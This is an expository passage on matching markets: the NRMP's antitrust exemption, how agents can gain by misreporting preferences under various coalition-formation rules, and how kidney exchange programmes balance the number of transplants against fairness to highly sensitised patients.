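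The NRMP still faces a political challenge. An earlier antitrust suit against it led Congress to pass a law in 2004 that protects the match from antitrust claims. In March 2025, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) opened an inquiry into whether this exemption harms applicants and patients by reducing competition. At a hearing that May, critics said that the match holds down residents' pay and mobility, and defenders warned of disorder without it (Perleoni, *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*). In a letter that December, the NRMP (2025) replied that the inquiry rested on significant misunderstandings. The committee's staff nevertheless called the system a hiring monopoly in *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), published on 27 March. According to MLex's *Medical residency program burdens market, US House committee report says* (2026), the committee asked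 Congress to repeal the exemption.

Gastroenterologists moved more when their fellowships used a match, which doesn't support the critics on mobility. Niederle and Roth found no difference in pay between the internal medicine specialties that used a match and those that did not. But both findings concern fellows, who are a few years further into their careers than residents, and a comparison between specialties cannot show what all residents would earn if hospitals had to compete for them without any match.

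## Whether agents gain by misreporting their preferences

In Newcastle, students and consultants got around the clearing house by agreeing on their first choices in advance. A single agent can also influence the result by misreporting its preferences. Morge and Nongaillard assumed that agents report truthfully, but an agent can gain by misreporting under both of their rules.

### Jugglers who lie

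The jugglers reach matching A under the selective rule when total satisfaction is the score and proposals come in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. In this matching, agent 4 loses a tie with agent 3 for the balls. If agent 4 reports 2 instead of 1 for the balls, it gets the place.

| Agent 4's report for balls | 3 alone | 4 alone | Both | Who gets the balls | True utility of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1 | 1 | −2 | agent 3 | 0 |
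| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | agent 4 | 1 |

The true total is still 17, but agent 3 now has nothing. Agent 3 could respond by reporting 3, and the two agents could keep raising their reports until both report the highest value allowed and tie again.

A larger misreport does more damage. If agent 4 reports 12 for the clubs instead of 5, it and agent 2 score 17 there together, while the two friends score 16. Agent 4 then keeps its place at the clubs, with a true utility of 5, agents 1 and 3 share the balls, and the true total drops from 17 to 12. When the score is minimum satisfaction, agent 4 only has to report 6 to have the clubs to itself, because nobody else values them above 5 before a friend arrives and the group therefore refuses every newcomer.

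Under the inclusive rule, agent 4 gains from the opposite lie. With truthful reports, the rule assigns agent 4 to the balls with agent 3, which gives agent 4 a utility of −1. If agent 4 reports that it dislikes balls, it never proposes to them and stays inactive, with a utility of 0.

### Why adding up reports rewards exaggeration

A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Rules that maximise the sum of reported values are not strategyproof, because an agent's report affects the outcome and a false one carries no penalty. Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, show this with two agents. If Vera values Wim's company at 0.6 and he values hers at −0.2, the sum is 0.4, so the clearing house puts them together. If Wim instead reports −1, the sum is −0.4 and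 he can stay alone, as he prefers. The lie cannot hurt him, because it changes the outcome only when Vera's value is between 0.2 and 1, and then it lets him stay alone.

Any rule that guarantees some fraction of the highest total must put the two agents together when the sum is positive, because separating them gives 0, and must separate them when the sum is negative, because putting them together gives less than 0. So no strategyproof rule has an approximation factor in additively separable games with dislikes. If nobody dislikes anyone and group size is unlimited, putting everyone together is strategyproof and gives the highest total.

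Even this easy case disappears when groups form around activities. Fomenko and Varricchio report that no strategyproof rule then has an approximation factor, even if all interests and affinities are non-negative. For example, Gus and Hana have a total satisfaction of 203 together at either the clubs or the balls. If Gus reports 3 instead of 2 for the clubs, the clubs look better and he gets his favourite activity.

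Under Nash welfare, an agent gains nothing by rescaling all of its numbers, but it can gain by changing only some of them. In the juggler example, Nash welfare selects matching C. If agent 3 reports −5 instead of −2 for being with agent 4, its reported utility in C is 0, so the product of the reported utilities is also 0. The best remaining matchings split up both the friends and the pair who dislike each other. If agent 3 also reports 0.5 for the balls, the best of these matchings give it the clubs. Agent 3's true utility then rises from 3 to 5, while agent 4's falls from 3 to 1.

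### Stable rules and honesty

Truthful reporting is easier to guarantee when agents care only about their place. *The Economics of Matching* (Roth, 1982) proved that under deferred acceptance with single places, no agent on the proposing side can gain by misreporting, and that no stable rule gives this guarantee to both sides.

If a rule always picks a stable matching, some agent can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose there are two applicants, p and q, and two colleges, X and Y, with one place each. Applicant p prefers X to Y, and q prefers Y to X. College X prefers q to p, and Y prefers p to q. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both applicants their first choice and one that gives both colleges theirs. If the rule picks the applicants' preferred matching, X can gain by reporting that it would accept only q, because the colleges' preferred matching is then the only stable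 one. If the rule picks the colleges' preferred matching, p can gain in the same way by listing only X.

Roth (1985) showed in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* that no stable rule makes reporting preferences truthfully the best policy for colleges that take several students, even if the colleges propose.

When agents care about their companions, honesty limits which groups may form at all. Rodríguez-Álvarez (2004), in *Strategy-Proof Coalition Formation*, looked for strategyproof rules with three further properties:

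- The rule is individually rational.
- If a new report leaves an agent's own group unchanged, it leaves everyone else's group unchanged too.
- If the rule can ever form each of several separate groups that together include everyone, it can also form them all at once.

In additively separable games, only the rules he calls *single-lapping* qualify. Under such a rule, any two permitted groups share at most one member, and if several permitted groups form a cycle in which each overlaps the next, one agent must belong to all of them. Four people could have the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, but not also the pair 4–1, which would close a cycle with no common member, or the trio 1–2–3, which shares two members with the pair 1–2. With 20 agents, the rule can permit at most 19 of the more than one million possible groups of two or more.

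Under this restriction, some permitted group is always the favourite of all its members, so the clearing house can use the top-coalition method. Members of the first group get their best outcome, so they cannot gain by misreporting. Later agents could gain only by joining someone who has already left with a group that person prefers, and no report of theirs can break up that group.

Lying can help an agent when all pairs are permitted and three agents' preferences form a cycle, with 1 most preferring 2, 2 most preferring 3, and 3 most preferring 1. Any rule that forms only pairs leaves someone alone, say agent 3. If agent 3 claims that 2 is its favourite, then 2 and 3 rank each other first, and Rodríguez-Álvarez shows that a rule with his properties must pair them. Agent 3 therefore gains by lying, and the same argument works for whichever agent is left alone.

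Therefore, no rule has all four properties for room-mates, or for college admissions in which students care about their classmates. This is true even when there is only one college, with two places and two applicants.

### Choosing teams in turn

Random serial dictatorship is one way to keep agents honest. Agents take turns in random order, choosing whole teams instead of courses, and anyone already on a team is skipped. An agent's report matters only on that agent's turn, when the agent gets the best team left according to the report, so lying cannot help.

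The people picked cannot refuse. If one of Ines's four guests drew first place, that guest would take her along, although she values each guest's company at −2. Giving people a veto lets them gain by lying again, as one of Rodríguez-Álvarez's examples shows. Ana chooses first, but only among groups that all their members prefer to being alone. She would most like to be with just Ben, and next with Ben and Carla. Ben most wants all three together, but he would also accept being with just Ana. By pretending that he would refuse to be with just Ana, he gets the group of three.

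### Friends and enemies

The impossibility assumes that agents can rank one another in any order. If each agent only sorts the others into friends and enemies, strategyproof rules can guarantee a fraction of the highest possible total satisfaction. Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio (2020) give several such rules in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games*.

For friends-first preferences, their basic rule groups agents linked by chains of friendship, regardless of who named whom as a friend. Elkind and colleagues used the same grouping to help the worst-off agent. An honest agent ends up with all its friends, and because one friend outweighs all possible enemies, it cannot do better by lying. Naming an enemy as a friend could only add more enemies.

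The rule's approximation factor is *n*, the number of agents. It does badly when only a few friendships connect a group. Suppose 99 people like one celebrity but regard each other as enemies, and the celebrity regards them all as enemies. The rule puts all 100 together, for a total satisfaction of 0.99, while grouping the celebrity with 50 admirers would give 25. With at least 2(*n* − 2) friendships, the factor is below 2.

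A lottery solves most of this problem. The clearing house assigns each agent to one of two groups by coin toss, then applies the basic rule within each group. The coin tosses do not depend on the reports, so agents still do best by reporting truthfully. About half the admirers end up with the celebrity, which is nearly ideal, and the expected factor is 4 in general. Without a lottery, no strategyproof rule can have a factor below 2.

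Core stability reduces total satisfaction more here. The core-stable grouping, which requires chains of friendship in both directions, is also strategyproof, but it puts the celebrity and each of the 99 admirers in a group of one, so total satisfaction is 0.

For enemies-first preferences, the clearing house can go through the agents in a fixed order and pair each free agent with the first free agent with whom friendship is mutual. An agent left alone could get a partner by lying only if that partner were an enemy. The total satisfaction is within a factor of (1 + √2)*n*, about 2.41*n*, of the best possible. Most of this loss comes from requiring the rule to run fast, since even fast rules that agents can manipulate can't do much better. *Strategyproof mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games* (Flammini and Varricchio, 2022) shows that a slow strategyproof rule can reach a factor of 1 + √2.

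The fixed order favours some agents because of who they are, which is unavoidable without a lottery. If agents 1 and 3 are enemies and both are mutual friends with agent 2, only pairing 2 with 1 or 2 with 3 gives a positive total, and nothing in the preferences favours either pair.

### An experiment with teams

Wright and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Team Formation*, measured how much honesty costs when teams have a fixed size and nobody dislikes anyone. They compared four rules:

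- Random serial dictatorship works as described above.
- In the Harvard Business School draft, the first few agents in a random order become captains and pick people in the way students pick courses.
- In the *one-player-one-pick draft*, which they invented, the turn passes to every agent. A captain adds someone to its team. An agent without a team joins its favourite incomplete one and, if there is still room, adds one person.
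- In their version of *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, agents get nearly equal budgets of artificial money. The clearing house sets a price for each person and adjusts the prices until the teams people want roughly fit together. Agents then choose in random order among the teams they can afford, and prices adjust after each choice.

Under both drafts, agents can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In one example with teams of three, Abe values Bea at 5, Cal at 4.9 and the others still available at almost nothing. Captain Dee likes Cal best and Bea least. If Abe truthfully takes Bea first, Dee takes Cal, and Abe gets 5.2 in total. If Abe claims to prefer Cal and takes him first, Bea is still available at the end, and Abe gets 9.9.

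Wright and Vorobeychik used random preferences for 20 agents in teams of five. In the "similar" cases the agents mostly agreed on who was valuable, and in the "scattered" cases they did not. They also used the rankings that 17 University of Michigan students gave one another in 1956, and the number of emails 32 researchers sent one another in a 1978 study. To check whether an agent could gain by lying, they tried 25 random changes to each agent's report while everyone else stayed honest.

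The table gives the average largest gain found from misreporting, the average utility per agent, and the share of agents with at most limited envy. An agent's envy of another team is limited if it would disappear once one particular member left that team. Each agent's values for all the other agents add up to 1.

| Measure | Data | Serial dictatorship | Business School draft | One-pick draft | Equal budgets | Highest total |
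|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from lying | similar | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | scattered | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | students | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Average utility | similar | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| | scattered | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| | students | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| | researchers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | not computed |
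| Limited envy | similar | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | not reported |
| | scattered | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.62 | not reported |
| | students | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.57 | not reported |
| | researchers | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.55 | not reported |

Serial dictatorship had only slightly lower total satisfaction than the other practical rules, but it was the least fair on every data set. The agents who chose first did far better than the rest, and popular agents did well because captains picked them along with other popular agents. When tastes differed, the one-pick draft had the highest total satisfaction of the four practical rules and the least envy.

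The equal-budget rule was the most vulnerable to misreporting of these four, despite its theoretical guarantee of honesty. That guarantee holds only in a market so large that no agent can affect the prices, and a class of 17 or 20 is far too small. Maximising total satisfaction also rewarded misreporting, and with scattered preferences an agent could gain up to 0.29 when the average utility was 0.35.

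Random changes to an agent's preferences can miss the most profitable misreport, so the gains in the table are lower bounds on what an agent could gain, and the Business School draft may be easier to exploit than it appears. Because the misreports were simulated, the experiment does not show how often people would find profitable ones or risk using them.

### Lies that are hard to find

More recent work requires only that a rule not make lying obviously attractive. A rule is *non-obviously manipulable* if no lie improves an agent's best or worst possible outcome over all the reports the others might make. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that every rule that always finds the highest total meets this condition in additively separable games, provided agents may report any number. Whatever Wim reports, Vera might report something large enough to bring them together or low enough to keep them apart,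 so his best and worst cases stay the same.

This can change when the scale is limited. If values must lie between −1 and 1 and the clearing house separates pairs whose values cancel out, Wim can report −1 and be sure to stay alone. Ferraioli and colleagues state that a rule avoids such lies if its outcome depends only on the sum of the two values for each pair, up to a common scale. A rule that separates all pairs whose values cancel out meets this condition, yet Wim can still gain by lying. Putting those pairs together removes the advantage in this two-agent case.

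Whether a rule that finds the highest total is non-obviously manipulable therefore depends on the answers an organiser allows. If values can only be −*x*, 0 or 1, with *x* above 1, such a rule can be non-obviously manipulable only if *x* is at least 2*n* − 3, where *n* is the number of agents. For 20 agents, that minimum is 37. Fomenko and Varricchio show that, when groups form around activities, every rule that finds the highest total is non-obviously manipulable if interests and affinities can be any numbers. If affinities can only be 0 or 1 while interests can be any numbers, no such rule is non-obviously manipulable.

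The weaker condition also permits better fast rules. With no negative values and at least three activities, a non-obviously manipulable rule can guarantee a factor of 2 − 1/*m* for *m* activities, while no strategyproof rule guarantees any factor. For friends-first preferences, *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences* (Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio, 2025) gives a fast rule whose factor approaches 4 without a lottery, compared with *n* for the strategyproof rule.

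These guarantees protect a clearing house from agents who know little about the others. But to gain by misreporting, juggler 4 only has to know that agent 3 also values the balls at 1, which people who practise together could easily know.

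## Kidney exchange: transplant numbers against fairness to hard-to-match patients

Patients in a kidney exchange have little to misreport, because medical tests decide which kidneys they can accept. Each agent is a pair consisting of a patient and a willing but incompatible donor. A coalition is a small group of pairs that swap donors, and a pair that stays alone gets no transplant. Models usually treat all compatible kidneys as equally good, so a pair's utility is 1 if its patient gets a transplant and 0 if not. Total satisfaction is then the number of patients who get a transplant.

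Blood groups rule out some donors. Patients with group O can accept only O kidneys, those with A or B can accept O or their own group, and those with AB can accept any. Antibodies rule out further donors, and patients whose bodies would reject tissue from an estimated 80 percent or more of donors usually count as *highly sensitised*.

### Cycles and chains

The clearing house draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. The result is the *compatibility graph*, and each cycle of arrows is a possible swap. This invented example has six pairs:

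| Pair | Its donor can give to the patients of |
|---|---|
| P | Q |
| Q | R, H |
| R | P, S |
| S | P, R, T |
| T | S |
| H | Q, R, T |

H's patient is highly sensitised and can accept a kidney only from Q's donor. Every other patient has at least two possible donors. Q can swap with H, R with S, and S with T. In the only cycle of three, P's donor gives to Q's patient, Q's donor to R's, and R's donor to P's. A cycle of four runs from P to Q to H to R and back to P.

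Most programmes allow only cycles of two or three patient-donor pairs, for reasons given in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007). Nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so a donor whose own patient has already received a kidney could back out. To prevent this, surgeons operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time, and three pairs need 9 to 18 doctors, about 12 nurses and almost six operating rooms. Last-minute tests also often reveal new incompatibilities, and a failure in a short cycle affects fewer people.

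Limiting the length of cycles reduces the number of transplants only slightly in a large pool. In simulations by Abraham and colleagues with 100 patients, an average of 40 received transplants when only two-way swaps were allowed, and 53 when cycles could be any length. With 10,000 patients, the averages were about 5,470 and 5,590. In *Efficient Kidney Exchange*, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver found that three-way exchanges add substantially to the number of transplants and larger ones add much less.

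An unpaired donor, who wants no kidney in return, can start a *chain*. This donor gives to the patient of one pair, that pair's donor gives to the next patient, and the last donor may give to someone on the general waiting list. Each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so if a donor backs out, the next pair still has its own donor's kidney to exchange. The operations therefore need not be simultaneous, and chains can be longer than cycles.

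Chains particularly help patients with few possible donors. *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* estimates that non-simultaneous chains raised the number of exchange transplants by more than 10 percent and the proportion of very highly sensitised patients who got one by more than 50 percent.

### Choosing the cycles

No donor can give twice, so the clearing house has to choose cycles that share no pair. The best choice for the six pairs depends on the limit:

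| Longest cycle allowed | Best choice | Transplants | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Q–H, with R–S or S–T | 4 | P and either T or R |
| 3 | P–Q–R and S–T | 5 | H |
| no limit | P–Q–H–R and S–T | 6 | none |

With a limit of three, the possible cycles are Q–H, R–S, S–T and P–Q–R. P–Q–R shares a pair with both Q–H and R–S, so only S–T can be added to it, for a total of 5 transplants. Without P–Q–R, the clearing house can arrange at most 4, by choosing Q–H and either R–S or S–T. Raising the limit from two to three therefore adds a transplant but leaves out H.

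Abraham and colleagues show that the problem is easy when cycles are limited to two patients, because it is then the maximum matching problem that the clearing house also solves for room-mates. It is also easy with no limit. The clearing house then assigns every patient exactly one kidney, and a patient assigned their own donor's kidney gets no transplant and counts as 0. Every such assignment splits into cycles, and fast algorithms find the assignment with the highest total.

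For any limit of three or more, the problem is NP-hard. The proof starts from a hard problem about triples. There are three sets of equal size and a list of permitted triples, each with one member from each set, and the question is whether some of these triples include every member exactly once. Turning each member into a pair and each triple into a cycle of three does not work, because arrows from different triples can combine into a cycle that matches no permitted triple. Abraham and colleagues therefore add extra pairs for each triple. With a limit of three, the construction works as follows:

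1. Each member of the triple gets a stand-in and two fillers. The two fillers can form a cycle of three with either the member or the stand-in.
2. The triple's three stand-ins can also form a cycle with one another.
3. Suppose every pair has to get a transplant. If the stand-ins form their own cycle, the fillers must form cycles with all three members. If not, the fillers must form cycles with the stand-ins, and the members have to get their transplants through other triples.

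So each triple includes either all three of its members or none. An algorithm that could tell whether everyone can get a transplant would also solve the problem about triples.

Memory was the first practical obstacle. The usual integer programme has a variable for every permitted cycle, and a simulated pool of 5,000 patients had about 360 million cycles of length two or three. CPLEX ran out of memory on all ten test cases with 1,000 patients. Abraham and colleagues' program starts with a few cycles and adds others only when they could improve the result.

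Suppose the program starts with the three swaps of two, which allow at most 4 transplants. It then gives each pair a value so that the values total 4 and those in each listed cycle add up to at least the number of transplants the cycle provides. Values of 2 for Q, 2 for S and 0 for the rest meet these conditions. The values in P–Q–R add up to only 2, but the cycle provides 3 transplants, so the program adds it to the list. The best total is now 5, with values of 2 for Q, 1 for R, 2 for S and 0 for the rest. No permitted cycle now provides more transplants than the sum of its values, and cycles that share no pair cannot have values totalling more than 5, so 5 is the maximum. If the best solution includes fractions of cycles, the program branches into cases and repeats the process in each.

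This method found the maximum for simulated pools of more than 10,000 patients, and the Alliance for Paired Donation, an American exchange, adopted it in place of CPLEX. Real pools are much smaller, with a couple of hundred pairs at most in 2014. Abraham and colleagues wanted an exact method because any lost transplant could mean an unnecessary death.

### The price of fairness

The highest total leaves out H, whose patient has the fewest other chances. This is a common problem. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, report that about 17 percent of adults on the American waiting list for deceased-donor kidneys were highly sensitised, compared with roughly 60 percent of patients in the national exchange. They define the *price of fairness* as the share of the highest total that a fairer rule gives up. Unlike the prices of stability and anarchy,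 it is 0 when nothing is lost. For the six pairs, including H reduces the number of transplants from 5 to 4, so the price is 20 percent.

They compare two rules. A *lexicographic* rule requires the matching to include a certain number of highly sensitised patients and then maximises the total. In its strictest form, it includes as many of them as possible. A *weighted* rule counts each transplant for a highly sensitised patient as 1 + β instead of 1. In the example, the choice with H is worth 4 + β, so H gets a place if β is above 1.

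The weighted rule is easier to compute because it only changes the value of each arrow. The lexicographic rule adds a condition on the whole matching, which makes the search for missing cycles much harder.

In theory, giving priority to hard-to-match patients loses few transplants. Dickerson and colleagues studied large random pools with cycles of at most three pairs and no chains. Under their assumptions about blood groups and antibodies, even the strict rule almost certainly loses at most 2/33 of the transplants, about 6 percent. With American blood-group frequencies, the limit is about 1.5 percent. In such pools, the clearing house can match nearly all highly sensitised patients without reducing the total number of transplants. The exceptions are group O patients whose donors have group AB. These patients need an O kidney, which patients of any blood group can accept, while their donors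 offer a kidney that only AB patients can accept, so matching one of them means another pair loses its transplant.

The bound assumes that antibodies rule out less than 40 percent of donors on average. In the national exchange, 60 percent of patients had antibodies against at least 80 percent of donors, so the average was at least 48 percent. Dickerson and colleagues state that similar results hold for higher averages.

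They also tested the rules on 73 runs of the national exchange between October 2010 and August 2013. The strict rule matched 4.1 percent fewer patients on average, or 0.55 fewer per run. About half the runs lost no matches. The largest proportional loss in any run was a third of its matches, and the largest absolute loss was four patients. Under the weighted rule, raising β gradually increased the average number of highly sensitised patients matched per run from about 2.9 to 3.8, while reducing the total matched from about 9.9 to 9.3.

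Most proposed matches never become transplants, for reasons such as illness or a failed final test. When Dickerson and colleagues modelled these failures and assumed that some matches were much more likely to fail than others, the strict rule lost nearly all of the expected value in some runs, because it had to include highly sensitised patients even through matches that would probably fail. In simulations that left out such failures, with pools of 10 to 500 pairs, the average loss was never much above 2 percent.

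Fairness rules can lose a far larger share of transplants when chains and long cycles are allowed. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) proves that, under both rules, the worst-case loss approaches 100 percent as the limits on chain and cycle length rise. Suppose an unpaired donor can either start a chain that reaches nine ordinary patients or give to one highly sensitised patient whose donor can help nobody else. If the highly sensitised patient counts ten times as much as an ordinary patient, the weighted rule chooses that patient and loses eight of the nine possible transplants.

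The same work proposes a hybrid rule that favours disadvantaged patients only up to a maximum price of fairness set by the organiser. If the maximum were 10 percent, H would not get a place, because including H has a price of fairness of 20 percent. On data from a large American exchange, the rule avoided the extreme losses. Other researchers have proposed giving every patient as even a chance of selection as possible. If exchanges were limited to two pairs, for instance, a coin toss could decide whether S swaps with R or with T.

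### Hospitals that keep their easy pairs

A matching with the most transplants is always core stable among the pairs. Only pairs without a transplant can gain, so a blocking coalition would consist entirely of such pairs. If they could form a permitted cycle, the clearing house could add it, and the matching would not have had the most transplants.

But hospitals care about all their patients. Suppose Q and H are at the same hospital. The matching with five transplants helps only Q's patient, while a swap between Q and H would help both. If the hospital arranges this swap itself, the clearing house can arrange only one more swap, either R–S or S–T, and the total falls from five transplants to four.

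A rule can prevent this by guaranteeing each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. In this example, the guarantee also reduces the total by one transplant, because the clearing house has to choose Q–H. Often, though, the guarantee doesn't reduce the total. Suppose a hospital has two pairs that can swap with each other, but each could also swap with a different pair elsewhere. If the hospital enrols both, four patients can get transplants instead of two, and both of its own patients still get one.

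Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, report that some hospitals were already enrolling only their hard-to-match pairs. Ashlagi and Roth show that, as pools grow, making full participation worthwhile for hospitals sacrifices few transplants in almost every case, although it sacrifices very many in the worst case. Without a guarantee that full participation is worthwhile, many transplants are lost. They also identify a rule that gives hospitals an incentive to reveal all their pairs. If hospitals did so, exchanges of two and three pairs would be enough for an efficient matching.

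In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy in force since 10 April 2026, requires all kidney sharing to go through the national scheme. A hospital may match a pair locally only if the pair missed a transplant because of a problem at the other hospital, a suitable local match exists and a panel approves.

### What national programmes maximise

The American national programme weights each match with points, and its clearing house chooses the exchanges with the highest total. *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) sets out the points used by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national transplant system. Every match gets 100 points. A patient whose antibodies rule out 80 percent of donors adds 125, one at 95 percent adds 500, and one at 100 percent adds 2,000. Previously, every patient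 at 80 percent or above added 125. There are smaller bonuses for children, previous organ donors and some blood groups. A match within one hospital adds 75 points, up from 25, which gives hospitals slightly more reason to enrol pairs they could match themselves.

Counting only the base points and those for antibodies, P–Q–R with S–T is worth 500 points, and the choice with H is worth 400 plus H's bonus. H therefore gets a place if antibodies rule out at least 80 percent of donors. At 100 percent, a match counts as much as 21 matches without a bonus, so in principle one of these patients could displace a chain of 20 such matches. Patients whose own donors have already given a kidney, but who have not received one themselves, get a million points, which amounts to absolute priority.

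The effect of the new scale is still uncertain. In *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*, Booker, Leishman and colleagues (2021) found no statistically significant changes in the first results, but noted that a benefit might appear with more time. HRSA's *Policies*, which lists federal changes to transplant rules up to November 2025, includes new blood-group rules for paired donation but no further change to these points.

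Australia and New Zealand run a joint programme mainly to increase living-donor transplants by finding matches for incompatible pairs. According to DonateLife, the Australian organ donation programme, it also aims to provide better immune matching for pairs who are already compatible.

The British scheme, which runs four times a year, ranks its objectives instead of adding them up. Each applies only if the earlier ones leave a tie:

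1. Arrange as many two-transplant exchanges as possible, including those contained in a three-transplant exchange.
2. Maximise the number of transplants.
3. Use as few three-transplant exchanges as possible.
4. Make as many of the three-transplant exchanges as possible contain a two-transplant one.
5. Maximise the sum of match scores.

The match score gives a patient 50 points for each earlier run they took part in and up to 50 for antibodies, with fewer points for tissue match and similar donor ages. Fairness to highly sensitised patients counts only after the number of transplants, and a patient gets more points for two earlier runs than anyone can get for antibodies.

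Even so, the British rules would give H a place. P–Q–R contains no two-way swap, so choosing it with S–T achieves only one. Choosing Q–H with either R–S or S–T achieves two, so the rules would select one of these combinations, even though it gives four transplants instead of five. The scores would then decide whether R or T is included. But if Q's donor could also give to P's patient, P–Q–R would contain a two-way swap and count towards the first objective. The options would then tie on that objective, and the second would select the five transplants, leaving H out.

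Britain gives hard-to-match patients more help through its unpaired donors. Before a matching run, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered these donors' kidneys to high-priority patients on the general waiting list, who are hard to match or have waited a long time. Its paper *Offering of Non-Directed Altruistic Donors to Tier A Recipients* (January 2026) shows what happened after a 2024 change to the score for how hard a patient is to match.

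| Year | Unpaired donors | Gave to a high-priority patient | Started a chain | Patients who got a kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 15 | 41 | 131 |
| 2023 | 63 | 7 | 42 | 129 |
| 2024 | 50 | 21 | 25 | 94 |
| 2025 | 65 | 26 | 24 | 105 |

At the 2023 average of about two patients per donor, the 65 donors of 2025 would have helped about 133 people instead of 105. But the high-priority patients had far fewer alternatives. From 2020 to 2025, they had antibodies against a median of 93 percent of donors, compared with 2 percent for the first patients in chains. Their median wait was 1,826 days, compared with 469 days for the first patients in chains.

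The paper gave the advisory group a choice of keeping the priority, ending it or applying it only before some runs. The April 2026 policy keeps it for the January and July runs and drops it for the April and October runs. The group will review this in February 2027.
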